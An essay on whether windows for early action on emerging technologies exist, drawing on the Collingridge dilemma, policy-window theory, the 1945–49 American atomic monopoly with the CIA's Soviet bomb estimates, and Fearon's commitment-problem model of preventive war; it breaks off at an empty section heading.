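# Windows for early action on emerging technologies: whether they exist and how their closing is detected

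## What a window for early action is

People who want to control a dangerous technology often say that the time to act is short. They have said this about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and encryption, and now say it about artificial intelligence. They usually call the remaining time a "window". In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) describes a possible "window of opportunity for coordinated action" on lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human operator. He argues that once a powerful state lets these weapons spread, eliminating them may be much harder than preventing their spread would have been.

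A window for early action is a period in which a given party can take a given measure that would work, and after which the same measure would fail or require far more money or effort. Anyone who argues for acting before a window closes is therefore predicting both that the measure would work now and that waiting would make it fail or become much harder. Either prediction can be wrong, and it is easy to argue hard for the second while taking the first for granted.

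### Four conditions

That definition has four conditions: some party has the power to act, it knows enough to choose a measure, the measure would work now, and the measure would fail or cost far more later. The first two are close to a pair in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, where the environmental lawyer Edward Parson holds that societies control a risk only when they have both knowledge of it and the capacity to intervene. He uses capacity to include legal authority, technical competence, an administration that can carry out the measure, and enough political support to adopt it.

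A supposed window can fail on any of the four. Autonomous weapons may be a case where the power is missing. Trager reports that after eight years of talks under a United Nations convention, governments had found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion. If the states that matter would never have accepted inspections, there was never a chance of a strict treaty to lose.

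Governments always had the power to restrict chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. But nobody knew that protecting the ozone layer was a reason to do so until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how the gases destroy it. Other measures fail because they would not work even when first passed. Parson gives the example of clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which researchers easily got around as their methods advanced.

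Advocates of early action most need the fourth condition, but leaded petrol shows how hard it is to tell whether it is met. At an American hearing in 1925, many experts warned that adding lead to petrol would probably harm people's health. According to the European Environment Agency, an alcohol additive worked equally well, and experts judged it cleaner. The United States still chose lead, and the rest of the world followed. *Ethyl lead gas history* records that leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986. Europe began its agreed phase-out in 1998.

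A claim about a window has to include what the measure is meant to achieve. A ban on leaded petrol still worked sixty years after 1925, so the window for getting lead out of petrol did not close that year. But if the aim was to spare people those sixty years of lead, the window was closing a little every year.

It also matters which condition failed. If the window has closed, a party could have acted earlier but can no longer do so with reasonable effort, and the natural lesson is to move faster next time. If the window was never open, moving faster would have changed nothing, because an agreement, a piece of science or a workable instrument was missing, and a campaign for urgency would not have supplied it. If the fourth condition fails, the window stays open, and the only loss from delay is the harm that occurs in the meantime. People who say "we were too late" after a failure of governance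 have often chosen one of these findings without noticing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known reason to expect windows to be narrow comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argues that avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing that they exist or are coming, and being able to change the technology to avoid them. He claims that these two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are plain, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

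*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 anyone could have easily altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog, leaded fuel or the effect on how people live. Now everyone can see these effects, but hardly anyone can change them quickly. A House of Lords debate from July 1908 gives some idea of what people knew early on (Hansard, 1908). The complaint was dust, and a Royal Commission had proposed three sensible remedies for this visible nuisance: altering the cars, treating the roads and regulating speed.

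Collingridge argued that technologies become harder to change through entrenchment, as firms, users and states come to depend on them. Other technologies also adapt to the established one, so changing it means changing many. Scale makes this worse. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge drew from cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge also described a loop in energy planning, in which planners expect demand to grow and build extra supply to be safe, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast.

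Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, so he recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, which would let people discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it either. Following the advice therefore requires some of the foresight that Collingridge says is unavailable. Croy resolves this by denying that knowledge arrives all at once. The consequences of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908, and for most technologies people can foresee some of the consequences but not all.

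Parson disputes the other half of the dilemma, the idea that control steadily gets harder. In his reading of the record, rules usually arrive late and then catch up. Countries had millions of polluting cars on the road before they started to clean them up. Advocates of regulation often fail in their first attempt or two, but their chances can improve as an industry grows, because the case for controlling it gets stronger and engineers show that the controls are affordable. Prediction is also easier than Collingridge supposed when a new machine does harm by a familiar route, such as exhaust or toxic waste.

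Nuclear power is the awkward case for Collingridge, who saw it as the strongest example of his dilemma. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and its radiation is projected to cause no deaths. Chernobyl was far worse, with about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. Parson still counts the industry's safety as a success, and attributes it to the small number of plants, their competent operators and near-universal agreement that they need strict rules.

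The extreme version of the dilemma, that late control never works, does not hold. But Collingridge's own words were "costly and slow", which describe the six decades of leaded petrol well. Leaded petrol fits the other half of his dilemma badly, because experts gave their warning at the start. Parson considers it acceptable for control to fall behind and catch up only if nothing in nature collapses suddenly or irreversibly during the lag. He also expects control to stay hard where the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, where the danger depends on what people choose to do with a capability, and where the technology is so loosely defined that a rule aimed at its name misses its target. He puts artificial intelligence in the last group.

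The critics establish that a technology's youth alone does not show that a window is closing, because control can fall and rise again. Anyone who predicts that control will fall permanently has to explain what will cause this.

### Three ways of closing

Entrenchment is one explanation of how a window for early action closes. It makes a measure harder to adopt, sometimes so hard that no government is willing to try, but the measure usually remains available. The ban on leaded petrol, for example, came late but still ended the fuel's use.

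Diffusion, by contrast, is the spread of a technology to more actors, which reduces the number of cases any one party can control. The leading party loses most. While it holds a lead (the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival), it may be able to set terms, withhold the technology or bargain over it. Once others can do the same things, they no longer have to accept its terms. Trager explains that diffusion is hard to reverse because keeping a capability from someone is easier than destroying it afterwards and preventing people from using what they have learned. Parson gives the example of gene-editing kits on sale for about $200. He argues that once thousands of hobbyists own them, we can only hope for the best unless someone intervened earlier in the research.

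Diffusion need not close every window at once, though, because it rules out only the measures that depended on the technology not having spread. Trager notes that the software for autonomous weapons is easy to copy, whereas building hardware for large swarms may take the resources of a major power. A state might lose the chance to contain the software and still have years to restrict the hardware.

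The last way is political change, when the people who could act lose the will or the votes to do so. The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who published his theory in 1984 after studying the American federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain it clearly in *Multiple streams analysis*. Kingdon describes three streams that flow more or less separately. In the first, problems compete for attention. In the second, specialists slowly develop policies and modify them until they look feasible and acceptable. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes possible when all three streams meet, which they do only briefly. Most such windows close before anyone has used them. Because attention shifts faster than policies can be designed, the people who succeed tend to be those who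 already had a proposal ready.

A political window can reopen, unlike the other two kinds. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, quotes Kingdon: "If a chance is missed, another must be awaited." Some windows open on a schedule, since elections recur and laws come up for renewal. To look for such regularity in Canada, Howlett counted how often six issues came up in Parliament between 1977 and 1992, and he found repeating cycles in all six. Acid rain had yearly and half-yearly cycles, and capital punishment had cycles of thirty months and five months. Because these are counts of mentions, they show that attention returned, but not that legislation followed.

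Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews work that separates an agenda window, in which an issue gets a serious hearing, from a decision window, in which a coalition forms to pass something. A disaster does not automatically open either window. Much depends on whether its causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Signé also describes one study of AI policy in which public discussion on social media shifted American lawmakers' attention when it concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, a study of the American opening to Myanmar in 2009, suggests that windows in foreign policy vary in size and are harder to exploit than the success stories imply.

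Scholars who use the vocabulary of Kingdon's theory do not all mean the same things by it, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. This makes claims about timing harder to test, because researchers may be tempted to identify a window only after a law has passed.

The three ways of closing also interact. After a lost vote, supporters normally have to wait for the next opportunity, and waiting brings some useful information. Whether the wait is tolerable depends on what happens to the technology in the meantime. If firms and users are becoming more dependent on it, the next law will be more expensive. If rivals are acquiring it, the next law may bind the wrong people. Most political defeats are therefore not "now or never", except when they coincide with rapid diffusion.

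### Governing early and striking early

Arguments about closing windows support two very different kinds of action. Pre-emptive governance means imposing rules or controls before a technology has caused the harm they are meant to prevent. An example is the American funding moratorium on experiments that sought to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals. (The term is unrelated to "preemption" in American law, where federal law overrides state law.) A preventive attack is the use of force against a rival because the attacker expects the rival to grow stronger, not because the rival is about to strike.

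The reasoning for early regulation looks like the reasoning for a preventive attack, since in both cases someone gives up the option of waiting because waiting will make action harder. But a rule applies to a technology and whoever uses it, while an attack is aimed at a particular rival, and its window depends on the balance of strength between attacker and rival. A rising state's promises may not prevent an attack, because it cannot easily bind itself not to use its future power. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

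The larger difference is how easily a mistaken judgement can be corrected. Parson wants controls adopted under uncertainty to include ways to tighten, loosen or redirect them as knowledge improves. A government can end a moratorium that proves unnecessary and resume the research, though the lost years may be a serious loss. Because a bombing raid can't be undone, a preventive attack needs much better evidence that the window is closing than a rule does, by Collingridge's own standard of easy correction.

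### Five questions for any case

People who discuss windows for early action usually make a single claim, that it is nearly too late. Historical evidence can help assess this claim if it is split into five questions.

1. What was the measure, and what was it supposed to achieve? Leaded petrol gives opposite answers for two aims.
2. Whose window was it? A state with a lead, a legislature and a group of scientists can have different powers over the same technology on the same day.
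3. What closed it, if anything did? Entrenchment, diffusion and political change leave different chances of trying again.
4. What indicator did people use? An indicator is something observable that they took as evidence that the window was open, closing or closed, such as a rival's weapons test or a count of votes.
5. Was the judgement right? People can err by a miss, which is a closing that nobody noticed in time, or by a false alarm, which is a declared closing that did not happen.

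The fifth is the hardest to answer, because the absence of a disaster has more than one explanation. Before physicists began colliding heavy nuclei in new accelerators at Brookhaven and near Geneva, a few experts thought the risk of destroying the Earth was serious enough to need a formal assessment. The assessments were reassuring, the experiments went ahead, and no disaster followed. Parson points out that one can read this as good risk management or as a gamble that succeeded.

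## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For just over four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It tested its first on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials knew from the start that the monopoly would end. In April 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told Harry Truman in his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that no other nation could catch up for some years, but that the United States could not keep its position indefinitely.

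While the monopoly lasted, the United States could offer to give it up in return for an agreement that put atomic energy under international control, with rules that bound every country. The aim was to prevent an arms race. This was a window only if the Soviet Union would have accepted some such agreement before it had its own bomb. American officials argued a great deal about how long the monopoly would last, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the people who drafted the early proposals seldom thought through how the Soviets would respond.

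### How long would it last?

The best-informed Americans' estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb differed by a factor of about five. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and his colleague James Conant told Stimson in September 1944 that the Soviets could do it in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought they would need twenty. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes the policy each man favoured.

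Bush and Conant thought secrecy would gain very little time and might push the Soviets into a race. They wanted a free exchange of scientific information, run by an international organisation with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. Groves expected the bomb to give the United States an advantage for a generation, which would have meant there was no hurry to trade it away. He wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 1945) that the country's "future will be much safer" if it kept its lead. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to build bombs as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable.

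Bush and Conant's forecast was nearly right, since the Soviet test came just under five years after their memorandum, but it made little difference. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to President Roosevelt, and in mid-1945 a committee of senior officials leaned towards Byrnes's position. A 1945 paper in the State Department's files gives the experts' view as "from four to twenty years", a range wide enough to support either policy.

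Groves's estimate of how long the Soviets would need to build an atomic bomb changed from month to month in late 1945. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, he gave up to ten years in September, five to twenty in October, and fifteen to twenty in November. Physicists who had worked on the bomb mostly guessed lower. Leo Szilard told Congress it might take six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five. Truman, according to War on the Rocks, thought the Soviets would "never" do it.

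The people with the most secret information tended to guess that the Soviets would take the longest to build a bomb. Groves knew that an Anglo-American agency, the Combined Development Trust, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he knew how much heavy industry a bomb required. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles, because the need for uranium and heavy industry slowed the Soviets most. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to force an impoverished country to build the bomb, however much its civilians suffered. He also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies inside his project, although he knew more about them than any other forecaster.

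### The offer to the Soviet Union

A direct approach to Moscow first met difficulty inside the American government. Stimson proposed one to the Cabinet on 21 September 1945, his last day in office. According to the Department of Energy, his colleagues spent the discussion on whether to share information about the bomb. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets.

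Bush tried again in November with a staged plan. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspection by the United Nations. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Byrnes adopted a modified version, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission to study the problem.

The most detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, followed in March 1946. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. They assumed that inspection would not be enough, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless in weapons. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would start far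 ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its materials and plants in stages, and its bombs last.

The denaturing part of the plan could not have worked as described. It was speculative, other scientists criticised it as soon as the report came out, and it has never done what the consultants hoped.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to negotiate. Baruch rewrote parts of the plan, but the Department of Energy regards enforcement as his only major change. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviets, whereas Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment. He also wanted a simple majority to decide these cases, with no veto for the great powers, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

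The public quarrel was mostly about the veto, which probably mattered little. As Baruch's critics pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. The order of the plan's steps was a more serious problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have given up almost nothing and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue.

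The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch presented his plan. His proposal reversed the plan's order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The veto would remain. Since only the United States had any bombs to destroy, it would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviets.

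According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946 and the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council. Ten members of the commission voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then neither the American nor the Soviet government was negotiating seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and kept talking for propaganda. The Soviets also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme.

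### The CIA's estimates

With no agreement in sight, the length of the monopoly mattered even more to American planners. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for predicting when it would end. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the office's successive estimates.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
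| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last of these estimates came out five days before the Soviet test. Burr (2009) cites a later one, dated 20 September 1949, in which the office again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, three weeks after the test. Steury writes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate". British intelligence did somewhat better, forecasting a bomb by January 1951.

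The analysts appear to have reached January 1950 by applying the American timeline to the Soviet program. They believed that in mid-1947 the Soviets had at most one very small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed about thirty-one months to get from that reactor to their first test, and thirty-one months from June 1947 is January 1950. The analysts called this date the "absolute lower limit" because it assumed that the Soviets would work as fast as the Manhattan Project had. This was a sensible way to set a limit, since, as Gordin notes, no country has yet built its first bomb faster than the Americans did.

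The analysts then concluded that the Soviets would probably be much slower. Western governments had restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment since April 1946, and by March 1948 the CIA thought that shortages were delaying the Soviet plants. The office also paid little attention to Soviet atomic energy. It wrote about eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949, and Steury could not find one devoted to the subject. The Berlin crisis and the Italian elections seemed more urgent.

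### Calcium against geology

Above all, the analysts believed that the Soviets were short of uranium. They began receiving evidence to the contrary in December 1946, when a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin. He said the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed his report and put the Soviet order at 30 tons a month.

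Calcium mattered because chemists can use it to turn uranium compounds into the metal that reactors need. It has to be extremely pure, because traces of boron or a few other elements will absorb neutrons and stop a reactor. The Soviets had ordered distilled calcium, and in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Henry Lowenhaupt, an analyst on the case, recalls searching with his colleagues for any ordinary use that would explain the order. German industry had used about five tons a month in radio tubes during the war, at only 95 per cent purity. American firms made three to five tons a year.

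Steury gives the American figure as total national output, but Lowenhaupt says it covered only non-atomic uses, so it can't be used to compare the two countries' uranium industries. The Americans normally made uranium metal with magnesium anyway. The figure does rule out an innocent explanation, since 30 tons a month is about a hundred times what American industry needed for everything else. Later in 1947, a source at the plant supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium sent on 26 July to Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. A German physicist who fled to the West after a job interview there had already reported that a team of German uranium specialists was working in the town, and intercepted letters confirmed it. An American laboratory then tested samples of the calcium and found them pure enough for reactors.

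In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Lowenhaupt calculates that 30 tons of calcium a month was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts took this to mean that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors totaling 500 megawatts. But geologists estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At 60 tons a month, this supply would run out in under four years.

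Either the Soviets had ordered far more calcium than they could use or they had more uranium than the geologists thought. In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts sided with the geologists. They wrote that the reserves could not support a project of this size and that the programme was "not proceeding well". Lowenhaupt later called this hubris. He admits the analysts had not considered that the Soviets might be planning sensibly and that the uranium figures might be too low.

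The analysts trusted those figures partly because they looked like hard science. Most of the analysts were physicists and engineers, and Steury suggests they were more comfortable with geological surveys than with informers' reports. The surveys also fitted what the analysts knew about the market. The United States had access to ores containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ores often contained 1 or 2 per cent, and the West had bought nearly everything else.

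But the surveys dated from before the war, when uranium was used mainly in yellow pigment and few people had looked for it, so they were a poor guide to what a determined search would find. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals. The CIA had no direct evidence of these mines, though it knew that the former director of a Czechoslovak uranium mine was prospecting for the Soviets near Tashkent. In July 1948 the agency told the president that Soviet reserves were larger than it had supposed. Six months later it reported that it lacked the information to revise its earlier estimates.

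After the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the estimates of Soviet uranium rested "entirely on geologic reasoning". Historians still disagree about what went wrong. Two reviewers in a Texas National Security Review roundtable blame the government for excluding outside scientists after the war, which left wrong assumptions unchallenged.

By mid-1949 the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The analysts relied instead on ore estimates, which allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most, so they assumed one large reactor rather than the two implied by the calcium. The first Soviet production reactor, at 100 megawatts, was smaller than either reading suggested, though the Soviets soon added others. Lowenhaupt thinks the estimates of quantities "weren't too bad". Calcium could show the intended size of the Soviet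 programme, but not when it would produce a bomb.

To estimate the date of the first Soviet test, the analysts needed to know when the first Soviet experimental reactor had started. They guessed mid to late 1947, but it had started on Christmas Day 1946. The United States had taken thirty-one months to get from its first reactor to its first test. If the analysts had added that to the correct starting date, they would have predicted a test in early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual one. Steury considers American experience a bad guide to the Soviet timetable, because the Soviets had help from spies, German scientists and published American reports, and knew that a bomb could be built. The close match may be luck, but the American timetable worked well for the period from reactor to test, and the analysts' error was in the starting date.

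The Bitterfeld records contained a clue to that date. The impurity limits that the Soviets sent the plant in November 1946 came straight from theory. In February 1947 the Soviets replaced them with much more realistic limits, because by then they had a working reactor to learn from. The analysts noticed the change but thought the new limits came from experiments with a small mock-up.

American analysts also missed an inference about the type of Soviet reactor. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either very pure graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July, was the last full joint estimate before the Soviet test. In a covering note, a State Department official wrote that there was now definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme and "not even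 low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The official also mentioned evidence that they had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, but suggested that the evidence might be wrong, or that they had built the plant before they had anything to process.

The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor, which the head of the Soviet programme had chosen in 1946 because it was quicker. Lowenhaupt points out that American analysts could have inferred the reactor type from the calcium evidence, because the Soviets were demanding a purity that graphite reactors require and heavy-water reactors do not. But the Americans used equally pure uranium in both kinds of reactor, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets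 might do the same.

Bitterfeld also offered a brief chance to sabotage the Soviet bomb program. In the spring of 1948, British and American intelligence officers planned to have their agent at the plant add a special form of boron to the calcium, which would spoil the uranium made from it. They obtained the boron and sent it to Britain, but then the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year. The agent could still have added boron to the raw calcium, but he refused to add enough to survive later distillation because he feared being caught. The Soviets tested their bomb before anyone could try again.

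### Detecting the test

The Americans learned of the Soviet test from radioactive dust, which their aircraft caught on paper-like filters. In September 1947 the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, had given the air force the job of detecting foreign atomic activity, and by the spring of 1949 a provisional network was operating. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many policymakers had opposed the programme because they were so sure of the American lead. Lowenhaupt believes that the early work on tracking German scientists, by the same people who misjudged the date of the Soviet test, encouraged the air force to start watching two years before anyone expected a test.

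On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska, and a Geiger counter found radioactivity on its filters. This was the monitoring system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. The air force sent up more flights to collect samples, and the British sent their own after the Americans warned them that the air mass would pass north of Scotland. The navy found traces in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory determined that the material had come from nuclear fission within about the past month. Others traced the winds backwards to estimate when the explosion had happened. By 19 September the air force's specialists had concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August, and Truman announced it on the 23rd.

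The Soviet leadership had hoped to keep the test quiet and had not known that the Americans could detect one, so it was probably stunned that they had. Without the filters, the United States would not have learned for some unknown time that its monopoly had ended. With them it knew within weeks, which was soon enough to change military planning but too late for any measure that depended on being the only country with a bomb. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that his agency had not been taken by surprise, since it had been wrong by only "a few months". That was true of the earliest date the agency had given for a Soviet bomb, but the date it had called most probable, which Senator Brian McMahon then read out, was wrong by nearly four years.

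### Was there ever an agreement to be had?

American intelligence missed the end of the monopoly. It is less clear whether the United States lost a chance at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure of the talks was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and that removing one or two would not have prevented it.

They put most weight on inspection. Inspectors with enough access to satisfy the Americans would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme. Time reported that Groves told the Senate he wanted inspectors who could go "into every man's house". Stalin opposed foreign inspectors of any kind, and from August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. American support for international control was weak too. The bomb made up for the small army the United States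 was keeping in Europe, and few officials worried about an arms race they expected to win.

Zaidi and Dafoe concede that they know much less about the Soviet side than the American. Papers from Stalin's files partly support their account. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that most of the papers concern the last three months of 1946. The talks were already failing by then, so the papers are good evidence against the Baruch Plan's prospects but much weaker evidence of what Stalin might have accepted two years earlier.

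The strongest argument that a chance was lost concerns that earlier period. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviets about the bomb project and begin talks on international control, warning that there would otherwise be an arms race. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking that he had made an impression, but he had mainly raised the suspicion that he might be a security risk. In September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb was "not accepted". A few days later Bush reported in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and Groves had been discussing Bohr's contacts as a security question. The next opportunity came at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, when Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive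 force.

An approach in 1944 would have avoided some of what went wrong in 1946. Neither side had a bomb yet, so there was no argument about who should disarm first. The two countries were allies, and most of their disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were still to come. The Soviets had a bomb project, but they sped it up only after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have been easier between countries of equal power. In 1944 the two were closer to equal in atomic weapons than they would be again for years.

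Bohr's approach seems unlikely to have produced an agreement. Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, so telling him would have shown goodwill but given him little news. Bohr had no plan for inspection or for dividing up raw materials, and Stalin would have found inspection just as hard to accept in 1944 as in 1946. When Stalin's government spoke of scientific exchange, it generally meant getting information from the Americans. Still, nobody tried Bohr's approach, and the evidence from 1946 cannot rule out that it would have worked.

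If there was such a window, it had closed by the time of Hiroshima or soon after, more than a year before the CIA's office issued its first estimate. A correct forecast of the Soviet test would not have reopened it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better information would have led to international control, and they suggest that credible news of Soviet progress might instead have strengthened the Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

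## Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes, considered and carried out

In the late 1940s some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. It is puzzling that rivals would fail to reach a settlement that avoids such preventive attacks. War destroys things that both sides value, so even when one side is losing ground, there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

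### The commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard explanation for preventive war, the commitment problem. No court or police force can hold a rising state to a promise of moderation, so the declining state compares a war today with the peace it will have to accept later, and sometimes the war looks better.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, for ever. A benefit one period away counts for d times as much as the same benefit today, where d lies between 0 and 1. One state is declining, so its chance of winning a war is p1 in this period and a lower p2 in every later one. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, and the declining state suffers a one-off loss of c from fighting.

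A prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − d) today, so attacking now is worth p1/(1 − d) − c to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will leave it just enough from the next period onwards to keep it from fighting, which is p2/(1 − d) − c. To buy peace in the meantime, the most the rising state can do is hand over the whole of this period's prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d[p2/(1 − d) − c], and the declining state attacks when

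p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d) + c(1 − d)²

Fearon writes the same condition using the rising state's chances of winning instead.

Suppose d = 0.9 and c = 1. The whole prize is then worth 10, war reduces the declining state's payoff by one period's share of the prize, and the right-hand side is 0.11. If the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.35 and it attacks, because fighting is worth 7 and waiting is worth at most 4.6. If its chance will fall only to 0.78, the left-hand side is 0.098. Waiting can then be worth up to 7.12, more than fighting, so the rising state can concede enough to prevent war.

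The tipping point is about 0.767, so a state in this position would go to war over a loss of just over three percentage points. That seems far too small a loss to cause a war. It does so here because the cost of war hardly matters in this version of the model. The rising state's later offer only matches what the declining state could get by fighting, minus the cost of war, so waiting only delays that cost by one period.

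*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead has the declining state make the offers, and assumes that war permanently destroys a fixed share of the prize. If both sides are patient, the declining state attacks when the drop in its chances of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive, exceeds the share that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the drop must be more than 25 percentage points, and if it would destroy half, no drop is large enough.

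Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. Speed matters as much as size, because a rising state can compensate its rival in instalments if the shift is slow. This may be why nuclear programmes provoke so much talk of preventive attack, since a programme can leave the military balance unchanged for ten years and then alter it within months.

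Fearon points out that in the model, neither side misjudges the other, and the declining state need not expect anyone to attack it later. It attacks because it dislikes the peace it would otherwise have to live with. In the model, a rising state may also avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, if it can. European powers once did something similar when they allowed each other "compensation" for territorial gains.

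Scholars disagree about the historical record of preventive wars. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as one. Fearon thinks that German fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much readier to risk war in 1914, but that it is hard to argue that this fear alone produced the war.

### Programmes that are hard to see

In Fearon's model the balance of power shifts without any government choosing it, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government chooses to make. If its rival could see the investment perfectly, there would be no war, because the threat of an attack would deter the government from investing.

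Because a government may hope to finish a weapon in secret and present it as an accomplished fact, its rival may strike without conclusive evidence that a weapons programme exists. David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, describes the lag between investing in a weapon and having it as the window in which a preventive war can happen. The temptation to attack is greatest when the evidence is poor and a war seems likely to be effective with little loss.

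Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme. In the model, an attacker need not be stupid or acting in bad faith to strike a state that is not building nuclear weapons, though critics of the Iraq war have alleged both.

Inspection may not solve this problem, because the Soviet objection of 1946 still applies. Inspectors who can see everything also learn where to bomb, so a government that fears attack has a reason to hide its programme even if it would gladly prove that the programme is peaceful.

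### American talk of preventive war, 1945 to 1954

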